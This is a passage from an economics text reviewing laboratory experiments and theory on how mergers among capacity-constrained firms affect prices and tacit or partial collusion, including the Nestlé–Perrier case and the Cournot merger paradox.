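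The experiment had 60 participants, with six groups in each kind of market. Each group stayed in one market throughout, so no firms merged during a session. The effect of a merger is therefore the difference in price between groups with three firms and other groups with two.

### What the largest firm can count on

The reasoning that gave a Nash price of 66 for two firms with 201 units applies to the other three markets too. Let k be the capacity of the largest firm. Its rivals can serve only 402 − k of the 300 buyers, so it can always earn 100 × (k − 102) by charging 100. To earn as much by selling all k units, it needs a price of at least

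100 × (k − 102) / k.

The largest firm never charges less than this floor, which means that each smaller firm can sell all its units by pricing just below it. In the Nash benchmark every firm earns on average the floor price times its capacity. Together they earn 402 times the floor price, which comes from 300 buyers, so buyers pay on average

134 × (k − 102) / k.

This Nash price rises from 32 when the largest firm has 134 units of capacity to 83 when it has 268, which is the unilateral effect of a merger. When the largest firm is bigger, it has more buyers who cannot go elsewhere, so it charges more, and the smaller firms can then charge more as well.

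A larger leader also makes collusion harder. If all firms charge 100, each sells 300/402 of its capacity and earns 74.63 per unit of capacity. A firm that slightly undercuts the others sells everything and earns almost 100 per unit. In the price war that follows, it earns the floor price per unit. The minimum discount factor is therefore

(100 − 74.63) / (100 − floor) = k / 402.

It is the same for every firm in the market, because all three profits are proportional to the firm's capacity. The small firm is exactly as tempted to undercut as the large one. The table shows why the minimum rises with k, using the profits of the largest firm before and after a merger:

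| | One of three firms with 134 units | Firm with 268 units, rival with 134 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit when all charge 100 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Profit from undercutting | 13,400 | 26,800 |
| Profit in a price war | 3,200 | 16,600 |
| Gain from undercutting, once | 3,400 | 6,800 |
| Loss in each later round | 6,800 | 3,400 |

In a price war, each of three equal firms loses about two-thirds of its collusive profit, while the merged firm loses only a sixth because its rival can serve just 134 buyers.

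The rivals cannot make the punishment harsher. In Miklós-Thal's market with unequal costs, a price war could wipe out the low-cost firm's profit because its rival was able to serve every buyer. Here a rival with 134 units has no hold over the 166 buyers it cannot supply. Harsher punishments could still deter the smaller firms, but collusion also needs the largest one to take part. (In the proposition that sums up these results, Fonseca and Normann write that a larger k reduces the minimum discount factor. This must be a slip, because their own equation gives k/402, which rises with k.)

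Fonseca and Normann simplified this theory from the model in *Capacity constraints, Mergers and Collusion* (Compte, Jenny and Rey, 2003). In that model, firms may divide the buyers in any fixed proportions, and collusion is easiest when the shares are proportional to capacity. A firm with less than its proportional share would have more unused capacity to fill by undercutting.

Compte and colleagues also show that the formula holds only if the smaller firms together cannot serve the whole market. If they can, the largest firm has no guaranteed buyers and a price war brings everyone's profit to zero, so collusion depends only on how much firms can gain by undercutting. Inequality can then help collusion. Suppose three firms have 900 units in total for 300 buyers. If each has 300 units, each can triple its sales by undercutting, and the minimum discount factor is 0.67. If two firms have 150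 units each and the third has 600, the third can use only 300 of them because there are only 300 buyers. Each firm can then at most double its sales, and the minimum falls to 0.50. In Fonseca and Normann's markets, the largest firm's rivals could never serve more than 268 of the 300 buyers, so the theory predicts that inequality hurts collusion there.

### Prices in the four markets

Observed prices in the table are averages from round 11 onwards, weighted by sales:

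| Capacities | Herfindahl index | Nash price | Minimum discount factor | Observed price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 134-134-134 | 0.33 | 32.00 | 0.33 | 64.69 |
| 160-134-108 | 0.34 | 47.91 | 0.40 | 43.56 |
| 201-201 | 0.50 | 66.00 | 0.50 | 78.44 |
| 268-134 | 0.56 | 83.00 | 0.67 | 73.39 |

(The formula gives 48.58 for the second market, slightly more than the 47.91 that Fonseca and Normann print.)

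Two equal firms charged the most, and three unequal firms charged the least. Prices did not follow either predicted order. They would rise from the top of the table to the bottom if firms competed one round at a time, and fall if the ease of collusion determined them.

With the number of firms held constant, unequal firms charged less than equal ones, as the theory of collusion predicts and the Nash benchmark does not. With equality held constant, two firms charged more than three. This fits the Nash benchmark but not the theory of collusion, which predicts that three equal firms can collude more easily than two. Fonseca and Normann estimated both effects together. Prices were 20.40 higher in markets with two firms than in markets with three (standard error 4.79), and 12.19 lower in unequal markets than in equal ones (standard error 4.74).

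In the full merger, from 134-134-134 to 268-134, the two effects work against each other. The estimated price rise of 7.27 (standard error 6.92) was not statistically significant. With six groups in each market, the data are consistent with anything from a price fall of about 7 to a rise of about 21, so we can conclude little about whether such a merger is harmless.

The figure of −12.19 is an average of two different results. Inequality lowered prices by 18.20 among three firms but by only about 6.3 between two, and the probability of a difference as large as the latter arising by chance was 8.5%. Yet the two-firm market was much more unequal, with a ratio of 2 to 1 between the largest and smallest firm, compared with about 1.5 to 1 among the three firms. The minimum discount factor also rose more in the two-firm markets (from 0.50 to 0.67) than in the three-firm markets (from 0.33 to 0.40).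 The theory may therefore predict the direction of the effect without explaining its size. Fonseca and Normann could not choose capacities that made both markets equally unequal, so the degree of inequality and the number of firms may both have contributed to the difference in results.

### Whether the equal firms colluded

Average prices were well above the Nash benchmark in the equal markets and below it in the unequal ones. Collusion is usually measured by how much of the distance from the Nash price to 100 the average price covers. By this measure, the equal firms colluded and the unequal firms did not. Three equal firms covered 48% of the distance, compared with 37% for two. Fonseca and Normann compared raw prices, so they do not draw this conclusion, which would also support collusion theory on the number of firms.

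The individual choices, however, do not look like collusion. All firms in a market charged the same price in only 12 of 480 cases, and that price was 100 in only two of them. No group charged a uniform price in two consecutive rounds. In the equal markets, nearly all prices were also ones that a participant could sensibly choose with only the current round in mind. Only 1 of 300 prices was below the floor in the 201-201 market, and 5 of 360 were in the 134-134-134 market. A firm that charges 90 may be colluding, or it may expect its rivals to charge more.

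Many prices in the unequal markets were lower than the theory can explain. When two firms had capacities of 268 and 134 units, 90 of 516 prices were below the floor of about 62. When three firms had capacities of 160, 134 and 108 units, 203 of 567 were below the floor of about 36. Firms that fail to collude should return to the Nash benchmark, not price below it, so a breakdown of collusion cannot be the whole reason for the low prices.

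Part of the reason is that participants in the role of the large firm did not price as the Nash benchmark predicts. In the benchmark, the firm with 268 units charges 100 half of the time. Participants in this role did so in 11.4% of rounds, and their median price was 74, close to the small firm's 70. In the market with 160, 134 and 108 units, the median prices were 49, 50 and 50, and there was no reliable difference between the three firms' price distributions. The largest firm could have earned a high profit by charging 100 to the buyers who could not go elsewhere, but few participants did this.

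Another difficulty for the theory is that the continuation probability, 5/6, was above every minimum in the table, so collusion at 100 was possible in all four markets. In the 268-134 market, the large firm would gain 6,800 once by undercutting, then lose 17,000 over the five more rounds it could expect. One of three equal firms would gain 3,400 and lose 34,000. Neither should undercut, so the theory, taken strictly, predicts a price of 100 in every market. Fonseca and Normann use the minimum only to rank the markets, and they concede that this is a rough way to interpret it. Dal Bó and Fréchette's results offer some support for this use, since cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma becomes more common as the future becomes more important, instead of starting abruptly at a threshold.

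### Spare capacity and price cycles

Fonseca and Normann (2013), in *Excess Capacity and Pricing in Bertrand-Edgeworth Markets*, tested another possible explanation for the higher prices in the equal markets, using only equal firms. They combined their two equal markets from 2008 with six new ones, in which each firm could sell more or less than before. There were again 300 buyers, who would pay up to 100.

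The idea goes back to the economist Francis Edgeworth. Suppose that two firms have 225 units each. Each firm slightly undercuts its rival's last price, so the price drifts down. When it nears 33, a firm earns as much by charging 100 to the 75 buyers its rival cannot serve. It raises its price to 100, the rival moves to just below 100, and the undercutting begins again. If every price between 33 and 100 comes up equally often, the average is 67. In a questionnaire after the session, one participant said she had undercut her rival until its price was around 30, and then set hers to 100 for a guaranteed profit of 7,500.

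| Capacity of each firm | Nash price | Average price in a cycle | Observed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms, 175 | 84.34 | 85.71 | 84.96 |
| Two firms, 201 | 69.08 | 75.63 | 78.44 |
| Two firms, 225 | 55.21 | 66.67 | 60.50 |
| Two firms, 250 | 40.23 | 60.00 | 54.04 |
| Two firms, 300 | 0.00 | 50.00 | 40.48 |
| Three firms, 116 | 70.00 | 79.63 | 73.51 |
| Three firms, 134 | 37.03 | 61.94 | 64.69 |
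| Three firms, 150 | 0.00 | 50.00 | 41.73 |

(The Nash prices for the two markets from 2008 are slightly higher here because the calculation allows only whole-number prices, as the experiment did.)

Prices fell as capacity grew, but more slowly than the Nash prices did. The minimum discount factor can't explain this fall because it is 0.50 for all five pairs and 0.33 for all three groups of three. Price cycles predicted average prices better than the Nash benchmark did when firms had a lot of spare capacity. Participants followed the cycle only loosely, and on average moved a little less than halfway towards the price that would have been best against their rivals' last prices. Full collusion was rare. In markets with two firms, both charged 100 in 3% of rounds, mostly in a single pair with 175 units each. In markets with three firms, all three never charged the same price.

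Fonseca and Normann suggest that a price cycle could be an imperfect form of tacit collusion. The firm that raises its price to 100 gives its rivals a round of good sales, and firms can risk being this predictable when spare capacity is small. But each step in the cycle is the most profitable reply to the rivals' last prices. If collusion means giving up a one-round gain for higher prices later, a participant who follows the cycle is not colluding.

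For the 2008 results, the cycle predicts a price of 62 with three firms of 134 units each and 76 with two firms of 201 each. These are only about 3 below the observed prices, so collusion isn't needed to explain prices in the equal markets. In the unequal markets, the same calculation gives about 68 for firms with 160, 134 and 108 units, where the observed price was 43.56, and about 81 for firms with 268 and 134, where it was 73.39. Participants there therefore priced more aggressively than the cycle predicts, and this needs explaining more than the high prices in equal markets do.

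The small firms may have kept undercutting. A firm with 160 units can count on 58 buyers, so it should raise its price to 100 when the market price falls below 36. Since a firm with 108 units can count on only 6 buyers, it gains by undercutting almost to zero. If the largest firm did not raise its price in time, no other firm had a good reason to stop the decline at 36. The small firm would then act as a maverick, a firm that prevents collusion by continuing to undercut. This is a conjecture, but it fits the many prices below the floor in the unequal markets, and it would make the smallest firm as important as the largest.

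### Remedies that make firms equal

Competition authorities often approve a merger on the condition that the merged firm sells some of its capacity to a rival. Such a sale can lower both measured concentration and the Nash price, which falls from 83 to 66 when the firm with 268 units transfers 67 to its rival. In the experiment, however, the price was higher with equal firms (78.44) than with unequal firms (73.39). Fonseca and Normann conclude that remedies which aim to make firms equal can backfire. As noted above, the price difference had an 8.5% probability of arising by chance, so the evidence that the remedy raises prices is weak, but there is better evidence that it does not lower them by the predicted 17.

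Compte and colleagues found the same danger in a real case, Nestlé's February 1992 bid for Perrier, the largest seller of bottled water in France. If the bid succeeded, Nestlé would sell Volvic, one of Perrier's main springs, to the other large producer, BSN. This would have left two firms of similar size, and the European Commission objected that they would probably collude. It also objected to a merger without the Volvic sale, because the merged firm would dominate the market. It approved the takeover and the Volvic sale after Nestlé promised to sell several brands and 3 billion litres of capacity to a new competitor.

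Compte and colleagues estimated each firm's capacity relative to the size of the market and calculated the minimum discount factor. The last column below adds the average price without collusion in the same model, as a percentage of the monopoly price when costs are zero.

| Outcome | Capacity relative to the market | Minimum discount factor | Price without collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the merger | above 1, 0.34, 0.34 | 0.59 | 54% |
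| Merger with the sale of Volvic | above 1, above 1 | 0.50 | 0% |
| Merger without the sale of Volvic | above 1, 0.34 | 0.75 | 88% |
| Merger as approved | above 1, above 1, 0.57 | 0.61 | 0% |

The companies' proposed plan made collusion easiest, and a merger without the Volvic sale made it hardest. Without the sale, the merged firm could have undercut BSN with little fear of retaliation, because BSN could supply only a third of the market. Compte and colleagues suggest that the companies' stated wish to avoid a dominant position may have fitted well with an unstated wish to collude. They guess that the Commission preferred its own solution either because it doubted that its powers covered joint dominance by two firms and wanted to avoid a court challenge, or because it simply counted the large firms.

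The capacities are rough, because the published decision left out confidential figures, and Compte and colleagues rely only on the ranking of the four outcomes. Without the sale of Volvic, collusion would have been hard, but the last column shows that the merged firm would hardly have needed it, which the ranking leaves out. About two-thirds of buyers would have had no other supplier, and prices would have reached 88% of the monopoly level even without collusion. Compte and colleagues themselves note that collusion is not very relevant when the small firms have very little capacity. Blocking the Volvic sale would have served buyers only if the two equal firms were nearly certain to collude.

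### Rivals who cannot see each other's prices

In Compte and colleagues' model, firms either charge the monopoly price forever or do not collude at all, so collusion among equal firms always looks worse for buyers than competition among unequal ones. *Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Asymmetric Firms* (Garrod and Olczak, 2017) changes one assumption and reaches a different conclusion. In its model, the number of buyers varies unpredictably and each firm sees only its own price and sales. This resembles markets where businesses sell to other businesses and negotiate discounts in private.

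A firm then has to judge from its own sales whether a rival has undercut it. Suppose the firms have 268 and 134 units and the number of buyers varies between 300 and 334. If both firms charge the same price, the large one sells to two-thirds of the buyers, or between 200 and 223. If the small firm undercuts it and sells all 134 units, the large firm sells between 166 and 200. The large firm therefore knows that the small firm has cheated if it sells fewer than 200 units. But if there can be up to 366 buyers, the large firm might sell as many as 232 units after being undercut, so sales of 210, for example, could result from either cheating or low demand.

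Cheating by the large firm is much easier to detect. Even with 366 buyers, its price cut would leave the small firm at most 98, fewer than the 100 or more the small firm always has when prices are equal. The smallest firm's price cuts are the hardest to notice because they take the fewest buyers from the others.

When sales do not reveal who cheated, firms can deter undercutting only by starting a price war whenever sales are low, even though low demand may be the real cause. Price wars then break out although nobody has cheated. The average price falls, and collusion requires more patience. If G is the probability that low demand alone sets off a price war, the minimum discount factor rises from k/K, where K is total capacity, to

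(k / K) / (1 − G).

Increasing the largest firm's capacity still weakens the punishment. Reducing the smallest firm's capacity raises G, which also makes collusion harder. The sizes of the firms in between make no difference, although Garrod and Olczak mention work by Bos and Harrington in which medium-sized firms do matter when only some firms join a cartel.

The next table applies Garrod and Olczak's formulas to three of the laboratory markets. Every number of buyers within the range is equally likely, the highest price is still 100, and the firms are patient enough to collude whenever collusion is possible. The prices are averages that include price wars.

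| Capacities | Competition, 300–350 buyers | Best tacit collusion, 300–350 buyers | Competition, 300–366 buyers | Best tacit collusion, 300–366 buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 134-134-134 | 53 | 78 | 59 | impossible |
| 201-201 | 76 | 100 | 79 | 83 |
| 268-134 | 88 | impossible | 90 | impossible |

If the number of buyers stays between 300 and 350, two equal firms can detect every price cut and hold the price at 100. A remedy that makes the merged firm give capacity to its rival would then raise the price from 88 to 100. If there can be up to 366 buyers, two equal firms fight price wars so often that even the best possible collusion gives an average price of 83. The same remedy would then lower the price from 90 to 83. Garrod and Olczak conclude that an authority should not assume that collusion between equal firms is worse than competition under a dominant firm.

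The two-firm markets also look worse for buyers than the three-firm market, whether or not demand is steady. When prices are hidden, three equal firms find it harder to collude than two. This agrees with the conventional view that fewer firms collude more easily, but it is the opposite of what the theory predicts when firms can see prices.

The model makes some strong assumptions. Buyers know every price, although the firms do not. A firm that undercuts must serve everyone who comes, up to its capacity, so it cannot hide the price cut by selling only a little more than usual. Garrod and Olczak report that their main results still hold if firms can hold back sales to some extent, provided that larger firms find this harder. Mergers in the model also bring no cost savings, so firms gain from a merger only if it raises the average price, whereas a real merger may be profitable for other reasons.

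Fonseca and Normann's participants saw every price and always faced 300 buyers, so they could monitor each other perfectly in Garrod and Olczak's terms. Remedies that equalise capacities are most likely to backfire under these conditions. The experiment's result is therefore a poor guide to industries with secret discounts and unstable demand.

Hidden prices also give firms a reason to form an illegal cartel. If members share their sales figures, they can tell a price cut from a fall in demand and avoid needless price wars. *Explicit vs Tacit Collusion* (Garrod and Olczak, 2017) compares this benefit with the risk of fines and finds that cartels are least likely in markets with a few equal firms, because tacit collusion works well enough there. In the steadier market above, two equal firms already charge 100 without talking, so a cartel would bring them nothing. Three equal firms could raise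 their average price from 78 to 100, and the unequal pair could raise theirs from 88 to 100. The result depends on demand, however. With up to 366 buyers, a cartel would add 17 to the price of the equal pair but only 10 to that of the unequal pair, which already charges nearly as much as buyers will pay.

Davies and Olczak's sample of large, unequal cartels fits this model, but such cartels may be easier to catch. Garrod and Olczak answer that objection with studies of cartels from times and places where they were legal. Those samples should not favour cartels that are easy to catch, and they also contain cartels that the conventional view would not predict. An authority that searches for cartels mainly in markets with a few similar firms may be looking where firms have the least need to meet.

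## Which firms merge: experiments with large and small sellers

In the markets Fonseca and Normann used to separate the effect of the number of firms from that of their inequality, even the smallest firm had a few buyers its rivals could not serve. Many real markets also contain sellers so small that their rivals could serve every buyer without them. In such markets, it may matter whether a merger expands a large seller or combines small ones. Two experiments test this by starting with large and small sellers and changing who owns the capacity.

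### Eleven units and three ways to own them

Davis and Holt (1994), in *Market Power and Mergers in Laboratory Markets with Posted Prices*, ran three treatments that differed only in how capacity was divided among the sellers. Supply, demand and the competitive price, at which supply equals demand, were the same in all three. Each seller posted a price at the start of a period and could not change it until the next one.

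Holt's textbook *Markets, Games, and Strategic Behavior* (2005) describes the design in more detail. The sellers could supply 11 units in total, and a simulated buyer wanted 8 units at any price above the competitive one, up to a limit. Holt defines market power as a situation in which the competitive price is not a Nash equilibrium, so at least one seller gains by raising its price alone.

In the baseline market, three large sellers had 3 units each and two small ones had 1 each. If a large seller raised its price, the other four could supply all 8 units that buyers wanted, so it sold nothing. Davis and Holt then moved 2 units from one large seller to the other two, giving capacities of 4, 4, 1, 1 and 1. The rivals of a large seller could now supply only 7 units, so it could sell 1 unit however much it charged. In the merger treatment, the three smallest sellers merged in a way that kept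 market power constant. On these numbers, the merged seller would have 3 units, and the two large sellers would have 4 each.

| Capacities | Units that a leader's rivals can supply | Units left for a leader that raises its price alone | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-3-3-1-1 | 8 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 4-4-1-1-1 | 7 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 4-4-3 | 7 | 1 | 0.34 |

The index, calculated here from capacity shares, rises by 0.05 in each step, so an authority that looked only at concentration would consider the two changes equally serious.

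Selling one unit at a high price must also earn more than selling four at the competitive price. In a session that Holt reports, the competitive price was 309 and the highest price the buyer would pay was 589. If every unit cost 250 (an invented figure, since actual costs differed between units), a leader would earn 236 by selling four units at 309 and 339 by selling one at 589. It would undercut its rivals until the price fell to about 335, where four units also earn 339, and below that it would do better to return to 589. As in the capacity-constrained markets of the previous section, no price is stable, and in the Nash benchmark sellers choose prices at random within a range.

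### Stronger leaders and merged small sellers

Holt's session had 30 periods with two leaders of 4 units, followed by 30 with the baseline capacities. Davis and Holt told the sellers how many periods there would be and gave them full information about supply and demand.

In all but one of the first nine periods, one of the leaders charged 589 and sold its single guaranteed unit. The other sellers raised their prices too, and the second leader reached 589 in period 9. It cut its price in the next period, and the other prices fell until the first leader returned to a high price and held it for four periods. Prices moved in two fairly tight cycles during the last 12 periods of this phase. When the capacities changed in period 31, the former leader tried a high price once more and sold nothing. Competition then drove prices down to the competitive level.

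Market power also raised prices considerably in the five other sessions, but Davis and Holt found that merging the small sellers had "little residual effect on prices". The merger reduced the number of sellers from five to three, but each leader still faced rivals with 7 units and still had one sale to itself. This would explain the result if the leaders' position determines the price.

This seems to conflict with Fonseca and Normann's result that inequality lowered prices. The starting points explain at least part of the difference. In Davis and Holt's baseline no seller had market power, so the shift in capacity created it. In Fonseca and Normann's markets every firm already had some, and prices in the equal markets were well above the Nash benchmark, so there was more collusion, or at least more high pricing, for inequality to disrupt. The largest firm in their markets also seldom charged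 the top price, whereas the leader in Holt's session charged it in most of the opening periods.

### Whether the leaders acted alone

Prices rose by considerably more than the Nash benchmark predicted. Holt concludes that market power both raises the price firms would charge without collusion and makes tacit collusion easier. The leader's behaviour in the reported session could reflect both effects. While its rivals charged low prices, charging 589 was in its own immediate interest if costs were high enough. After they followed with higher prices, it could have earned more by slightly undercutting them and selling all four of its units, but it stayed at 589.

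Wellford (1993), an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, was more doubtful in the survey *Antitrust* that sellers use market power at all. In an older design with five sellers, either of two low-cost sellers could raise the market price from $2.60 to $2.85 by withholding two of its five units, since those two earned it only a 5-cent commission each. Its profit would rise from $1.75 to $2.40, but the other low-cost seller would earn $3.00 because it would sell all five units at the higher price.

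In eight posted-price markets that Davis and Williams ran, the two low-cost sellers together withheld more than one of their ten units in only 8 of 146 periods, and five of those cases came in the first two periods of trading. Prices were still above the competitive level. Wellford infers that the sellers were colluding tacitly and may not have noticed their market power. She adds that Vernon Smith had found similarly high prices in 1965 in markets where sellers had no market power, perhaps because their spare capacity was small.

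Davis and Holt's design addresses the last point, since spare capacity at prices above the competitive one is 3 units in all their treatments. Counting the units offered may also miss some uses of market power, because a seller can post a high price, offer all its units and still sell only what its rivals leave, as the leader in Holt's session did. But Wellford's doubt still applies to the size of the effect. The experiment shows that market power raised prices, though not exactly how much of the rise came from the leaders acting alone and how much from mutual restraint among the sellers.

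High prices did not stop much trade. Across the studies that Wellford surveys, buyers and sellers realised on average more than 90% of the possible gains from trade, so market power mainly moved money from buyers to sellers.

The results also depend on the rules of trade and the type of buyer. Holt reports that when Holt, Langan and Villamil ran the older five-seller design as a double auction, in which both buyers and sellers call out offers, prices reached the competitive level in about half the sessions. Sellers in a double auction can cut prices late in a period to sell their last units. Simulated buyers also cannot refuse a price that is worth paying. In *Strategic Buyers, Horizontal Mergers and Synergies*, Davis and Wilson compared simulated and human buyers in 40 posted-price markets with four sellers. With simulated buyers, prices rose after mergers, though apparently by less when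 the merger also cut unit costs. With human buyers, prices were lower and more variable, and the predicted effects of mergers disappeared. Davis and Holt's results are therefore most relevant to markets with many small buyers who cannot bargain.

### Cartels that leave some firms out

The merger experiments so far asked whether all the firms in a market would collude, but real cartels often include only some of them. *Partial Cartels and Mergers with Heterogeneous Firms* (Gomez-Martinez, 2017) mentions two examples. The five members of the citric acid cartel of the 1990s had about 60% of production. The members of a European cartel in industrial copper tubes, which lasted from 1988 to 2001, had about 75%, and at least two significant producers stayed out.

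Gomez-Martinez ran 64 markets at the University of Amsterdam with 176 participants. There were 120 buyers, each willing to pay up to 10 for one unit. Production cost nothing, and prices had to be whole numbers. In half of the markets, six firms had capacities of 80, 70, 60, 20, 20 and 20. In the other half, the firm with 70 units had merged with one of the small firms, so the capacities were 90, 80, 60, 20 and 20. Each market lasted 15 rounds, after which participants played another 15 with new rivals and a newly assigned firm.

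Before rounds 1, 6 and 11, all firms decided simultaneously, without consulting each other, whether to join the cartel. Those that joined paid 20 points and could chat with the other members for up to five minutes, but their agreements were not binding. All firms, members or not, then chose their own prices in every round and could see everyone's past prices and profits.

No firm in either version of the market has market power in Holt's sense. Even the firm with 90 units has rivals that can supply 180, more than enough for all 120 buyers. The Nash price is 1 before and after the merger, so any effect of the merger on prices must come through collusion.

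A partial cartel has to live with firms that undercut it. If the members charge 10, every outsider charges 9 and sells all it can produce, and the members share the buyers who remain. Total capacity is 270, so a cartel with capacity S has

120 − (270 − S) = S − 150

buyers. It needs more than 150 units of capacity to sell anything. The smallest combination of firms above that has 160, or about 60% of the market. Each member sells the same fraction of its capacity, (S − 150)/S. It could sell everything by undercutting, after which a price war would reduce its profit almost to zero. Ignoring the size of the price step, the minimum discount factor is therefore

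150 / S.

This gives 0.56 if all firms join, with or without the merger. A theory that assumes every firm joins therefore predicts that the merger will not affect collusion. However, the Herfindahl index based on capacity shares rises from 0.22 to 0.26, which would suggest that the merger might harm buyers.

### Why the merger unsettles the cartel

A firm may be willing to keep its promises to a cartel and still prefer not to belong to it. Gomez-Martinez borrows a test for this from Bos and Harrington's theory of partial cartels. A cartel is internally stable if no member would earn more as an outsider, and externally stable if no outsider would earn more as a member. These are the profits per round, in points, before the merger:

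| Capacity | All charge 1 | All charge 10 | The three large firms charge 10, the others 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 36 | 356 | 229 |
| 70 | 31 | 311 | 200 |
| 60 | 27 | 267 | 171 |
| 20 (each) | 9 | 89 | 180 |

A small firm earns twice as much outside the cartel as it would in one that included everybody. Each of the three large firms, however, would lose profit by leaving. If the firm with 60 units left, the other two would have 150 units, one too few to have any customers, and the cartel would collapse. The departing firm's profit would fall from 171 to 27. The three-firm cartel is therefore stable, and its minimum discount factor of 0.71 is the lowest of any stable cartel in the market. It also spreads profits fairly evenly, including between members and outsiders.

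After the merger, the two largest firms have 170 units between them and can keep the price at 10 without the third:

| Capacity | All charge 1 | The three large firms charge 10 | Only the two largest charge 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 40 | 313 | 106 |
| 80 | 36 | 278 | 94 |
| 60 | 27 | 209 | 540 |
| 20 (each) | 9 | 180 | 180 |

The minimum discount factor for the three large firms falls from 0.71 to 0.65, so they are less tempted to cheat than before. But the firm with 60 units now earns 209 inside the cartel and 540 outside it, as long as the other two continue, so it would rather not be a member.

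Every stable cartel after the merger is less attractive. A cartel of the two largest firms needs a discount factor of 0.88, and the firm with 60 units, outside it, earns five times as much as either member. A cartel of the firms with 80, 60 and 20 units would have 10 buyers and need a discount factor of 0.94. Its smallest member would earn 12.5 points a round, only 3.6 more than in open competition. Over five rounds, that gain would not cover the 20 points it costs to join the chat.

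### Which cartels formed and what happened to prices

No cartel included every firm, because the firms in a market never all charged 10 in the same round in any of the 64 markets. All of them joined the chat in only 11 of 192 cases. Partial cartels, meaning at least two firms that charged 10 and sold something while others charged less, appeared in 16 of the 32 markets without the merger and in 16 of the 32 with it. In each treatment, 6 of the 16 came in the first half of the session and 10 in the second, which suggests that participants needed practice.

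Without the merger, most cartels consisted only of large firms, as the theory predicts, while after it most contained both large and small firms, which also fits the theory. The theory also predicted cartels of just the two largest firms, but none formed, and Gomez-Martinez suggests that participants thought such a cartel unfair. Quite a few cartels contained just the three large firms, although in theory these are unstable after the merger. These last two findings may have the same cause. The firm with 60 units gains by leaving the cartel only if the others continue it, so it has no reason to leave if they would rather return to competition.

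Gomez-Martinez reports that prices were about 20% lower with the merger. The probability of so large a difference arising by chance was 11%, so this average alone is weak evidence. Grueb, in *Mergers and partial tacit collusion*, cites the experiment as finding no significant effect of mergers on prices.

The evidence is stronger for markets where enough firms joined the chat. When those firms had at least 60% of total capacity, prices were about 30% lower with the merger, a gap that would arise by chance only 2.5% of the time. When they had less, no cartel could work, and prices were about the same with and without the merger. Members also kept to their agreements for an average of 4.8 of 15 rounds with the merger, compared with 8.9 without it.

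Comparing only markets with enough members could mislead, because participants chose whether to join and the merger influenced that choice. The markets that reached 60% with the merger may therefore differ in other ways from those that reached 60% without it. The same number of markets had a working cartel in both treatments, which reduces this concern. The statistics also rest on only eight independent groups per treatment, because participants met some of the same people in both halves. Gomez-Martinez estimates that the merger lowers prices more when more capacity joins the chat. This estimate (−4.96) is reported as significant, but its printed standard error (4.84) is almost as large, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint.

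The experiment's results count most strongly against the assumption that all firms join the cartel. Compte and colleagues made this assumption when they analysed Nestlé's bid for Perrier, and Gomez-Martinez warns that such an analysis can miss important effects of a merger. In this experiment, the assumption would have led to a prediction of no change, but cartels broke down sooner after the merger, and prices fell where cartels had enough members. The theory of partial cartels correctly predicted the direction of these changes and was partly right about which cartels would form after the merger.

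Inequality also seems to have helped firms decide who should stay out of a cartel. Gomez-Martinez reports that Clemens and Rau had earlier allowed partial cartels among identical firms, but every cartel that formed included all of them. When firms are identical, nothing indicates which of them should get the better position outside the cartel. In Gomez-Martinez's six-firm market, the three large firms were the obvious members, and the small firms earned about as much outside the cartel as the members did.

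### One leader's power and a cartel's

The two experiments measure different effects of a merger. Davis and Holt changed what a leader could gain on its own, while Gomez-Martinez kept the Nash price at 1 so that the merger could affect only collusion.

| Change in capacities | Herfindahl index | Can one firm gain by raising its price alone? | Effect on prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-3-3-1-1 to 4-4-1-1-1 | 0.24 to 0.29 | No before, yes after | Large rise |
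| 4-4-1-1-1 to 4-4-3 | 0.29 to 0.34 | Yes, equally before and after | Little change |
| 80-70-60-20-20-20 to 90-80-60-20-20 | 0.22 to 0.26 | No, neither before nor after | About 20% lower, not significant |

The index rises by similar amounts each time and does not predict the result. The same calculation explains both experiments better. A group of firms can charge a high price and still have customers only if its capacity is greater than the spare capacity of the whole market. Spare capacity is 150 units in Gomez-Martinez's market, and no firm has more than 90, so several firms must cooperate. In Davis and Holt's market, spare capacity is 3 units. A seller with 3 units needs a partner, but one with 4 can raise the price alone. Moving one unit to each leader therefore made cooperation unnecessary.

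The comparison is limited because only Gomez-Martinez's firms could talk to each other, though talking would probably have mattered less to a leader that needed nobody's agreement. In Gomez-Martinez's market, a merger of the two largest firms, with 90 and 80 units, would have had the kind of effect that Davis and Holt found. The new firm would have had 170 units and could have charged 10 to the 20 buyers whom the others could not serve. As separate firms, the two never managed to do this together.

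## A merged firm in a quantity-setting market

When sellers with limited capacities merge, the merged firm has more capacity than either had before. But in a Cournot market where every unit costs the same and no firm has a capacity limit, a merged firm has no advantage over its rivals. Standard theory then predicts that most mergers reduce the merging firms' combined profit. Salant, Switzer and Reynolds pointed this out in 1983, and economists call it the merger paradox.

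### Why merging should lose money

Suppose the price is 60 minus total output and production costs nothing. In the Nash benchmark, each of n firms produces 60/(n + 1) units and earns 3,600/(n + 1)². If two of three firms merge, their combined profit falls from 450 to 400. If two of four firms merge, it falls from 288 to 225.

| | Merging firms' joint output | Each rival's output | Price | Merging firms' joint profit | Each rival's profit |
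|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three firms | 30 | 15 | 15 | 450 | 225 |
| After two of the three merge | 20 | 20 | 20 | 400 | 400 |
| Four firms | 24 | 12 | 12 | 288 | 144 |
| After two of the four merge | 15 | 15 | 15 | 225 | 225 |

While the two firms are separate, each ignores that its extra units lower the price the other receives. Once they merge, they take this into account and cut their output. If the third firm kept producing 15 units, the merged firm would do best with 22.5 and would earn about 506, more than the 450 the two earned separately. But the higher price makes it profitable for the third firm to produce 18.75, which reduces the merged firm's profit to about 422. The merged firm then cuts its output again and the third firm expands again, until both produce 20.

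The loss arises because theorists treat the merged firm as one firm among the rest, as if its partner had closed. Salant and co-authors showed that a merger in such a market is profitable only if at least 80% of the firms take part. With ten firms, nine have to join, and with three or four, all of them do. Rivals gain without doing anything, so each firm would rather let others merge. Lindqvist and Stennek (2005, *The Insiders’ Dilemma*) found in the laboratory that this can stop even profitable mergers.

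The paradox does not arise when firms set prices. Deneckere and Davidson showed in 1985 that a merger of two price-setting firms is profitable. The merged firm's rivals respond to its higher price by raising theirs, as followers did in Fonseca's experiment.

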